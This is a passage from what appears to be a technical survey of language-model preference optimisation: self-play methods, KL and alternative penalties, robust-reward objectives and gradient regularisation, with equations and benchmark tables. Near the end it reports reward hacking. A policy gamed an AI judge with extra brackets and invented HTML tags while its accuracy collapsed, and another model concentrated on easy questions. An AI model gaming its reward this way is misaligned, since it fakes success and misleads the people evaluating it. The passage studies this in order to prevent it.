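Small steps therefore don't keep the policy near its starting point. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers a fabricated answer to a detailed one 80% of the time, and the policy gives only these two answers. The fabricated answer's win rate against the policy is then always 0.3 higher than the detailed one's. With η = 1, the log-odds of the fabricated answer rise by 0.3 per round, and its probability goes from 1% to 17% after ten rounds, 80% after twenty and 99% after thirty. The KL divergence between the policies before and after any single round is never more than about 0.011 nats. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSPO* that even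 a self-play method that penalises moving away from a reference model reduces to the multiplicative-weights update if it periodically replaces that model with the current policy.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T, but they don't prove this for the final policy. To use the average, developers would have to store every policy and choose one at random for each response, which is impractical for large models.

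SPPO worked well with only three rounds of training. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts and used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to judge the responses. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, while iterative DPO peaked at 24.2% in round two and fell to 22.3% in round three.

### Why a penalised game settles down

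The regularised game adds a penalty for each player:

P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π'‖π_ref)

The player who chooses π wants this to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low, so each pays for its own distance from the reference model. At the equilibrium,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/β )

As with an ordinary reward, the equilibrium policy π* is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), but here r is the response's win rate against π* itself. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the reweighting can raise the reference odds of one response over another by at most a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore gives little protection against a response that the judge wrongly prefers.

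Without a penalty, a game can have many equilibria. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of them is an equilibrium. With a KL penalty, the game has only one equilibrium. The probability of winning is linear in a player's own policy, and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so each player has a single best reply to any opponent. If there were two equilibria, some player would have two best replies to the same opponent, which is impossible.

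The penalty can also stop the cycling. To see how, start with a policy that gives the list half the time and the route and the story a quarter each. This is also the reference model. Without a penalty, the policy follows the multiplicative-weights update. With a penalty, a standard method called online mirror descent gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

The table compares the two for η = 6 and β = 0.05. Each entry gives the percentages of lists, routes and stories.

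| Round | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 25 / 25 |
| 4 | 21 / 61 / 18 | 31 / 46 / 23 |
| 9 | 14 / 10 / 76 | 41 / 32 / 27 |
| 14 | 87 / 7 / 7 | 34 / 40 / 26 |
| Limit | None | 37 / 37 / 26 |

Without the penalty, the policy shifts towards whichever answer beats its current most probable one, and each swing is larger than the last. A smaller step slows this down, but the policy still moves away from the equilibrium in every round. Its average over rounds 0 to 13 is 33 / 29 / 38, much closer to equal thirds than most of the individual policies are. With the penalty, each round also shrinks the policy's log ratios to the reference model by 30%, which outweighs the movement away from the equilibrium. The final policy then converges to a compromise between equal thirds and the reference model.

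The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the cycling at a given step size. At β = 0.02 with the same η, the cycling would continue.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that, under online mirror descent, the final policy approaches the regularised equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/T. Such results usually assume that the probability of each response can be adjusted independently, whereas a neural network's parameters affect many responses at once. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for a broader class of policies if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. With a weaker penalty, training may be unstable because the opponent changes as fast as the policy.

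They remove this condition by adding a second penalty, for distance from an earlier policy. In practice, the earlier policy is a moving average of past parameters. As with the double penalty of He and colleagues, the penalty for distance from the initial model limits the total drift, and the penalty for distance from the recent policy steadies the updates.

These guarantees don't remove the exploration problem that Nan and colleagues identified, in which training with a weak penalty can require exponentially many comparisons.

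### Mixing the reference model into the opponent

In Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

The new policy is then proportional to π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)). The only difference from online mirror descent is the opponent, which is π_mix instead of π_t. Munos and colleagues prove that

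KL(π*‖π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction ηβ, so the distance does not shrink if β is zero. The second term is the error from taking a finite step. With steps that get smaller over time, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 nats therefore takes about 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how much slower convergence may be with a weak penalty.

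Developers can't sample whole responses directly from π_mix, so they blend the two models' log-probabilities for each next token. The resulting distribution over responses differs somewhat from π_mix.

Munos and colleagues tested the idea on summarisation and set the blend's weight on the reference model, ρ, separately. The policy plays against itself at ρ = 0 and against the supervised model at ρ = 1. The table gives each policy's win rate in per cent, as judged by the large language model PaLM 2.

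| ρ | Against supervised model | Against RLHF | Against self-play (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The policy trained only to beat the supervised model beat it less often than the other policies did. One likely reason is that a policy learns little from an opponent it already beats nearly every time. Small values of ρ look best, but the result at 0.25 is lower than those on either side, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all the game-based methods and did not present the experiment as evidence that one method is better.

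### Online IPO is self-play

IPO, the method that aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser, was not designed as a game. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that it becomes one when the current policy generates both responses. The IPO loss for a pair is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is log(π/π_ref) for the winner minus log(π/π_ref) for the loser. Suppose a judge prefers y to y' with probability p. If both possible labels appear in these proportions, the average loss is lowest when the log ratio of y exceeds that of y' by

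(p − ½)/β

For p = 2/3 and β = 0.1, this is 1.67 nats. Averaging over opponents y' from the same policy turns p into the win rate of y, and the gradient of the loss becomes proportional to

−E[ ( P(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ) ∇ log π(y) ]

Gradient descent on the online IPO loss raises the policy's payoff in the regularised game against a frozen copy of itself, so online IPO and self-play make the same average update. This average update is zero only at the game's equilibrium. Online IPO's updates may be less noisy than self-play's because each IPO update uses both responses in a pair.

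Online DPO doesn't always have the same solution as the game. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with only two possible responses, the solutions match only if judges prefer each response equally often. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO.

Calandriello and colleagues also combined IPO with Nash-MD's blended sampling in a method called IPO-MD. It samples both responses from a blend of the trained policy and the reference model, with weight ρ on the reference model. When training converges, the blend is the equilibrium of a game with penalty strength β/(1 − ρ), so setting ρ = 0.25 makes the effective penalty one third stronger. The trained policy is not itself this equilibrium and lies further from the reference model than the blend does.

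They compared the methods on news summaries. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. They tuned β for every method and ρ for those that use it, then trained each method three times. PaLM 2 judged the summaries on 2,000 prompts per comparison. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8 | 60.0 |
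| Nash-MD | 62.1 | 60.8 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| RLHF | 79.1 | 77.8 |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so blended sampling brought no measurable benefit. This casts doubt on its advantage at ρ = 0.125 in the earlier experiment, where the researchers had not tuned the methods separately. The lead over RLHF is harder to interpret, because RLHF used a reward model instead of a preference model and the researchers chose its checkpoint differently.

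At low β, IPO and DPO behaved similarly, but IPO's results deteriorated much faster as β increased. Runs with stronger penalties also needed more training steps to reach their best performance. Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small model and a single task, so it is unclear whether the results extend to general assistants.

### RSPO adds a penalty to SPPO

SPPO has no lasting tie to the initial model, so it is a good test of what such a tie adds. Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO), from Tang, Yoon and colleagues, adds one term to the SPPO loss:

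E[ ( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η (P(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )² ] + λ R(π, π_ref)

Here R is any measure of distance from the initial model, and λ is its weight. Unlike β, λ does not give the penalty strength on its own, because it also has to be compared with η. Nash-MD's blended sampling works only with the reverse KL, whereas RSPO can use other divergences without changing how it samples.

For the reverse KL, they estimate R as the average of (log(π/π_ref))². If training could fit each response separately, the loss would be lowest at

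log π(y) = [ log π_t(y) + λ log π_ref(y) + η (P(y ≻ π_t) − ½) ] / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.5, the initial model therefore has a weight of one third in every round, and the step towards winning responses is a third smaller. If win rates stayed the same, three rounds would move the policy about as far as 1.4 rounds of SPPO, and no number of rounds would move it further than two rounds of SPPO would.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if R is at least as strongly curved as the reverse KL and the samples come from the current policy. The forward KL does not meet the curvature condition, but a combination of forward and reverse KL can.

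The RSPO experiments trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on the same 60,000 or so prompts as SPPO. Each of the three rounds used a different third of the prompts, with five responses per prompt and PairRM as the judge. The experiments also included a nine-round run of SPPO, to check whether it only needed more training. The table gives AlpacaEval results for Mistral, with length-controlled win rates in per cent and average lengths in characters. RSPO's penalty combined forward and reverse KL.

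| Round | SPPO win rate | SPPO length | RSPO win rate | RSPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 1,802 | 23.2 | 1,763 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 1,909 | 27.9 | 1,992 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 2,051 | 35.4 | 2,286 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 2,301 | – | – |
| 7 | 25.5 | 2,471 | – | – |
| 9 | 24.5 | 3,402 | – | – |

SPPO peaked at 29.2% in round three, then declined as its answers grew much longer. RSPO started lower but reached 35.4% in round three, which SPPO did not match even with extra unpenalised rounds. On LLaMA, the win rate after three rounds was 43.7% with a reverse KL penalty and 38.8% without one. On Gemma, it was 51.8% with the penalty and 50.5% without.

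Gemma's gain of 1.3 points may be due to chance, since the new runs of SPPO on Mistral scored about 1.5 points higher than the published ones in the first two rounds, although the method was the same. The gains of about 5 points on LLaMA and 6 on Mistral are too large to explain this way.

### Which divergence works best

The next table compares penalties after three rounds. Length-controlled win rates are in per cent, and lengths are in characters. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more variety. The results without a penalty are from the published SPPO models, and the forward KL results use λ = 0.1.

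| Penalty | Mistral win rate | Mistral Self-BLEU | LLaMA win rate | LLaMA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 0.758 | 38.8 | 2,066 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2 | 0.691 | 43.7 | 2,504 |
| Forward KL | – | – | 36.6 | 1,948 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4 | 0.714 | 41.8 | 2,465 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0 | 0.739 | – | – |

The reverse KL accounted for most of the improvement on both models. Chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm and so penalises large ratios more heavily, helped only a little. The forward KL made answers shorter but lowered the win rate. Adding some forward KL to the reverse KL helped slightly on Mistral, where length was more of a problem, but lowered the score by almost two points on LLaMA.

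The forward KL was at a disadvantage in these tests. Its main version estimated the divergence by averaging π_ref/π over the policy's own samples, and this ratio becomes huge for responses that have become very unlikely under the policy. The researchers limited the resulting gradients for stability, which weakened the penalty where a forward KL should act most strongly. They also tried an estimate based on the reference model's samples, which avoids this problem, but they give fewer results for it.

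The reverse KL produced the most varied answers. Tang, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the reference model already has several peaks and that the penalty preserves them, as in the earlier example of lists and stories.

### What the RSPO results support

Tang, Yoon and colleagues attribute SPPO's decline to over-optimisation of PairRM, a small preference model that may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. The growing length of the responses fits this explanation. But they don't report whether PairRM's ratings kept rising over the nine rounds while a better judge's ratings fell, a pattern that would strengthen their case. Without that comparison, unstable updates could also explain the decline.

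Part of the penalty's benefit seems to come from better optimisation of the proxy reward. At round three, PairRM, which supplies that reward, ranked the penalised policy's answers above SPPO's 57% of the time. On LLaMA, the reverse KL made answers about 440 characters longer, and on Mistral, a larger λ made them longer still. A penalty that only kept the policy close to the initial model should have kept answers closer to that model's length. The results don't include each policy's KL divergence from the initial model, which would help to settle this.

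The penalty also reduces the size of each step, so a natural control would be SPPO with a smaller η. Tang, Yoon and colleagues ran SPPO only with its default settings. For RSPO, they tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each base model, and the results were sensitive to both. On Mistral, reducing the forward KL's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the final win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. If they chose the settings using AlpacaEval scores, the reported gains on that benchmark are probably somewhat too high.

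RSPO also scored higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but these benchmarks rely on AI judges too. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, gave almost equal overall scores on Mistral, 0.719 for RSPO and 0.716 for SPPO. None of these measures is a gold reward like the one in the controlled experiments, where the proxy learns from the same model that later scores the policy.

An illustrative example by Tang, Yoon and colleagues also shows less about over-optimisation than it seems to, because the result depends on where the reference point lies. In their simple game, the proxy's equilibrium is on one side of the true equilibrium and the reference point is on the other, so a penalty towards the reference moves the solution closer to the true equilibrium. If both points were on the same side, the penalty would move the solution further away.

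Replacing PairRM with a larger judge is another way to improve self-play. On LLaMA, SPPO performed about as well with an 8-billion-parameter judge as RSPO did with PairRM, and Tang, Yoon and colleagues describe the 0.44-point improvement with the larger judge as modest. A penalty takes much less compute than a judge twenty times the size of PairRM, but it provides no information about which of two unfamiliar answers is better.

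## Penalties on quantities other than distance from the reference

A KL penalty does not depend on whether an answer is good or bad. Other methods penalise quantities more closely related to errors in the reward. Which one makes sense depends on where those errors come from. There may be too little data on some responses, the reward may become less reliable as the policy's output shifts, or the reward may have sharp peaks that true quality lacks.

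### A worst-case reward for responses outside the data

When comparisons are scarce, many reward functions fit them about equally well, yet ordinary training picks one and trusts it everywhere. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, instead look for the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward function:

max over π of min over r of { L_BT(r) + η ( E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) }

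Here L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, y is a response from the policy, y₀ is a response from a baseline distribution, and η is a positive weight. The minimising reward function gives the policy's responses low rewards without contradicting the comparisons too much. Subtracting the baseline's reward is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

Suppose judges preferred response A to response B and never saw response C. Lowering C's reward doesn't affect the loss on the data, so a policy that often gives C has a poor worst case. Lowering A's reward below B's would increase the loss, so a policy that gives A is safer. The method therefore assumes that the labels are broadly right and that the danger comes from unlabelled responses.

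### How the worst case becomes a supervised loss

Finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy would be impractical. Liu and colleagues avoid this by first swapping the maximum and minimum, so that the policy is chosen for a given reward function. The swap is valid if the set of reward functions is compact and the objective is convex in r, or nearly so. Rewards that are linear in known features can meet these conditions, but the functions a fixed-size neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set.

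The KL term is needed at this step because it gives every reward function a single best policy. Without it, several policies could tie under the worst-case reward, and some of them would do badly under other plausible rewards.

For a fixed r, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), and its regularised value is β log Z. The problem then reduces to

min over r of { L_BT(r) + η E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] }

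The last step is DPO's substitution, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The terms in Z cancel, both in the comparisons and in the second part. Apart from a constant, this leaves

L_DPO + ηβ E[−log π(y₀|x)]

The second term is a supervised loss on the baseline responses. If these are the preferred responses in the dataset, the term is the NLL loss that several methods add to DPO. If they come from the reference model, it equals ηβ KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant, so the same argument can justify a forward KL penalty, provided the comparisons cover the reference model's responses.

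In the example with one comparison, the DPO loss approaches zero as B's probability does, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between A and C. The supervised loss on A is 0.69 if A has a probability of 50% and zero if it has 100%, so adding this loss with even a small weight favours giving the remaining probability to A. Changing β can't create this preference, because for a single pair it alters only the size of the gradient, not its direction.

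Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true reward approaches that of any policy the data cover well, with an error proportional to 1/√N for N comparisons. They assume that the true reward is among the candidate functions and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. With R = 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound exceeds 50 at any usual confidence level, which is ten times the largest possible error. It therefore describes how quickly the error shrinks as comparisons are added, but is too loose to usefully estimate the error for a particular model.

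### What the supervised loss changed in practice

The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters. The Mistral-based model was trained on preference data for about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma-based model on about 7,000 pairs. The preferred responses served as the baseline, and η was 0.005. At that value, the formula gives the supervised gradient only a hundredth of a pair's initial DPO weight. That gradient can still matter when the winner and loser are similar, because their gradients then largely cancel in the DPO loss.

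The supervised loss kept the preferred responses noticeably more probable during training, as expected, since it rewards this directly. On AlpacaEval, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 15.4% to 15.5% for Gemma. In GPT-4's comparisons of answers to 150 held-out prompts, the supervised loss beat plain DPO by 56% to 44% for Mistral and 54% to 46% for Gemma, but the sampling error with so few prompts is about four points.

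These gains are small compared with other differences between runs. A publicly released model trained with DPO on the same data as the Mistral model scored 13.2% on AlpacaEval, eight points below the DPO run by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also treat the falling probability of preferred responses as a sign of over-optimisation. Shi and colleagues found that the models that gave preferred responses the highest probability did not win most often, which makes this measure doubtful. Plotting a gold reward against the implicit reward would have tested for over-optimisation more directly.

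### Correcting bad labels, over-optimisation and length together

The supervised loss trains the model to imitate the response labelled as preferred, even if that label is wrong. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-COV, which combines this loss with a length penalty and a correction for wrong labels.

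The label correction gives each pair an adjustable number ξ, which can explain away a label that the policy finds implausible. Let m be the winner's lead in implicit reward, including the length term. The pair's preference loss is then

λ|ξ| − log σ(m + ξ)

where λ is the cost of using the adjustment. For λ below 1, the best ξ is zero if m is at least log(1/λ − 1), and otherwise makes up the difference. Substituting this back shows what the correction does: a pair's weight in the gradient is the usual 1 − σ(m), but never more than λ. In ordinary DPO, the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently the other way get weights close to 1, and these are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled.

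At λ = 0.7, the cap applies only when the loser leads by more than 0.85. At λ = 0.1, it applies until the winner leads by 2.2, so nearly all pairs have the same weight early in training.

In the online setting, Chen and colleagues reverse the sign of the supervised term and apply it to responses from the reference model. This gives the exploration bonus used in XPO.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran the online version for three rounds, using an 8-billion-parameter preference model to label new pairs, which they mixed with half of the offline dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval. The untrained reference model scored 4.92%.

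| Corrections | Offline | Offline, 25% of labels changed | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 6.29 | 6.03 | 6.58 |
| Wrong labels only | 7.04 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| Over-optimisation only | 5.50 | 5.92 | 6.23 |
| Length only | 7.30 | 6.38 | 6.19 |
| All three | 7.61 | 6.50 | 7.87 |

When used alone, the term meant to reduce over-optimisation did worse than plain DPO in every column of the table. Its weight was ten times smaller in the combined method, so the table doesn't show whether it helped there. An ablation that removed one correction at a time would show this. With a quarter of the labels changed, the label correction alone did better than the full method.

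All the differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the sampling error is about 0.9 points at a win rate of 7%. The online gain of 1.3 points over plain DPO is therefore weak evidence at best. Offline, the length penalty raised the win rate by a point but barely changed the average answer length, so shorter answers can't explain that gain.

The theory also covers less label noise than the experiment. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to

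√( (total label noise + log of the number of candidate rewards) / N )

again leaving out constants and minor terms. If the total noise grows only like log N, the error goes to zero as data accumulate. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the noise grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking.

### Hedging against regret

A policy that maximises one estimated reward puts everything on the response with the highest score. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make it hedge instead. They assume that the errors in the proxy reward for one prompt, added up over all responses, are at most δ. They then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

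min over π of max over s of { max_y s(y) − Σ π(y) s(y) }, where Σ |s(y) − r(y)| ≤ δ

Here r is the proxy reward and s is a possible true reward. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same s, not a total over training rounds.

The worst case has a simple form. It leaves every reward unchanged except one, which it raises by δ. If that response is y, the best alternative becomes worth r(y) + δ, while the policy gains only δπ(y). The worst-case regret is therefore

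δ + max_y [r(y) − δπ(y)] − Σ π(y) r(y)

The maximum falls on a response that has a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy, and raising that probability can lower the policy's worst-case regret.

In the example about Paris, the proxy rewards of the plain, detailed and fabricated answers are 0, 1 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the total error is 6. With δ = 6, the best hedge gives the fabricated answer 83% of the time and the detailed one 17%. Always giving the fabricated answer has a worst-case regret of 2. The hedge lowers this to 1.67, but its expected true reward is still −0.67. With δ = 12, the fabricated answer's share falls to 58%, and as δ grows further, the shares of all three answers approach one third.

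These ideal policies don't depend on the reference model, so a rare answer has no disadvantage. A KL penalty with β = 4 held the same fabricated answer to 3%. At its limit, the hedge would give every possible text the same probability, and almost all of those texts are nonsense. In practice, the starting model and the limited length of training prevent this.

A more familiar approach, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the worst-case value instead of minimising the worst-case regret. With the same budget, its objective is Σ π(y) r(y) − δ max_y π(y), which penalises concentration on any response, however well it scores. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret gives a true reward at least as high as maximising worst-case value whenever the proxy ranks responses correctly. This can fail when the ranking is wrong, as in the Paris example, where the worst-case-value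 policies at δ = 6 have an expected gold reward of 0, compared with −0.67 under regret minimisation.

### What the method adds to the proxy reward

For training, Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the proxy reward changed to

r(y) + δ w(y), where w(y) = exp( (r(y) − δπ(y))/τ ) / Z

Here τ controls the smoothing, and Z makes the weights add up to one. The correction is a bonus, largest for responses that score well but have low probability. It depends only on the proxy reward and the policy's probabilities, so it adds no new information about which responses are good.

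The algorithm can't sum the weights over every possible response, so it estimates them from each GRPO group. It rescales the responses' probabilities to add up to one within the group. Suppose a group has two responses, each with a proxy reward of 1, and their rescaled probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With τ = 2 and a rescaled budget of 5, the bonuses are 0.42 and 1.89, so training shifts probability towards the less likely response.

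The bonus becomes tiny when one response in the group is far less likely than the rest. If the second response's rescaled probability were 0.00005, neither bonus would exceed 0.001. Whole responses often differ in probability by factors this large, so the strength of the correction depends heavily on how the software scales the probabilities.

The reference model does affect the size of the budget, which increases with the policy's KL divergence from it:

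δ = δ₀ + α KL(π‖π_ref)

A known inequality motivates this choice. If h(y) is the size of the reward error on response y, then for any positive number c,

E_π[h] ≤ (1/c) ( KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(c h)] )

In the Paris example at β = 1, the average error is 0.472 × 6, or 2.8, and with c = 1 the right-hand side is 3.2. The bound implies that the average error can be large only if the policy has moved far from the reference or the reward was already unreliable under the reference. The KL divergence is used here to measure how much to distrust the reward, and the objective doesn't penalise the divergence directly.

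Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy reward model agreed with a larger, gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method at its highest gold reward, averaged over five runs, with rewards measured as gains over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
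| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The full method had the highest peak, but the simpler version did worse than GRPO without correction. The gain therefore depends more on the smoothing and the growing budget than on the basic idea. The gold reward could still decline if training went on too long. Wang and colleagues did not include a run with a KL penalty, the usual remedy, so the comparison doesn't show whether a bonus works better.

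The gold model never supplied training rewards, but the procedure uses a stronger reward model to estimate the initial budget and tune the other settings. A developer who has such a model could train on its rewards instead, if running it on every sample doesn't take too much compute.

### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues build on their explanation for the benefit of reference resets, which is that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are probably errors. Gradient regularisation steers the policy towards flatter regions directly, by maximising

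J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J(θ) is the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters θ, and γ is the strength of the penalty. No reference model appears in the objective, so the policy can move any distance as long as it avoids steep slopes.

Calculating the exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The algorithm estimates them from two ordinary gradients. With L = −J as the loss, it computes

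g₁ = ∇L(θ)

g₂ = ∇L(θ + εg₁)

and then restores the original parameters and updates them with

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε

The fraction estimates how quickly the gradient changes along its own direction. (The exact gradient of the squared norm is twice as large, which only changes the scale of γ.) In the maths experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so each update reduced to g₂, the gradient at a point where the loss was slightly higher.

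At the foot of a sharp peak, the reward rises more and more steeply, so g₂, the gradient a little further back, is smaller than g₁ and the correction shortens the step. Near the top, the correction lengthens the steps, which makes it harder for noisy training to settle there.

In principle, g₂ requires new responses from the shifted policy, but reusing the first batch worked well enough. The penalty then adds little to the total time. On the MATH benchmark, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per update, and the second gradient raised the time for the update itself from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

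### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument connects the parameters to the responses, and the responses to reward errors. At a flat optimum, small parameter changes lower the expected proxy reward only slightly. These changes also alter what the policy writes, so nearby responses should have similar proxy rewards. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy whose outputs are continuous and normally distributed with a fixed spread, and for a proxy reward whose slope changes gradually.

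The next step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the difference between two responses' true rewards is at most a constant C times the distance between them. If two responses are within a distance d and their proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Cd, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Let q be the probability that two samples from the policy form such a pair. Compared with the true reward, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss is then higher by at least

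2 (σ(K) − σ(Cd))² q

For K = 3, Cd = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this is about 0.04. Flatter optima have a smaller q, which removes this source of error. But the formula is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't guarantee an accurate reward, and the penalty doesn't prevent wrong scores that are constant over a broad region.

The assumptions also fit text poorly. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts, and changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for instance using a model's internal representations, but acknowledge that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not be continuous.

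The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from the summarisation task with a gold reward model. With a strong gradient penalty, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's summaries fell below its starting value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets. However, the loss also depends on how hard the pairs are to rank, so it could have fallen because the summaries differed more in quality.

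### Comparing no penalty, KL and gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The AlpacaFarm results are percentage win rates against the dataset's own responses, and the GSM8K results are percentage accuracies.

| Task and reward | Parameters | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
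|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

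The gradient penalty gave the best result in every row. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model and judged the final answers. The win rates therefore measure how well the policy's answers matched GPT-4.1 nano's preferences despite the reward model's errors, but not whether people share those preferences.

The AI judge on GSM8K was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer alongside the policy's. Without a penalty, the policy still learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The gradients grew as this over-optimisation began, so their size might be a warning sign. The KL penalty prevented the worst of the damage, and the gradient penalty allowed the policy to learn more.

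With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. A rule won't score a wrong final answer as correct, so the penalty had less to protect against. But the total reward was still imperfect, because it gave up to 3 points for formatting and only up to 2 for correctness. Without a penalty, the smaller model focused too much on formatting. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

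The KL runs had some disadvantages. In the maths experiments, the researchers set β to 0.05 without tuning it, although Shah and colleagues found that smaller values worked better on maths. They tried two learning rates for the runs with a gradient penalty and with no penalty, but report no such search for KL. They also put the KL estimate in the loss again, which can give the wrong gradient. On AlpacaFarm, they tuned the strength of both penalties and tried more values for KL, so the gradient penalty's 6-point lead at 3 billion parameters is harder to dismiss.

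The gradient penalty's advantage on AlpacaFarm also depended on the reward model's quality. In the repeats at 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty helped most with the weaker reward models and did slightly worse than resets with the most accurate one. A better judge can partly replace the penalty. On GSM8K, a policy trained with the penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes respectively, so the penalty saved little time.

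On the harder MATH benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.3% accuracy to 54.8% without a penalty and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a KL penalty on this benchmark. They grouped the questions by how often the initial model solved them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unpenalised model's accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. They interpret this as a kind of reward hacking, in which the model concentrates on easy questions.

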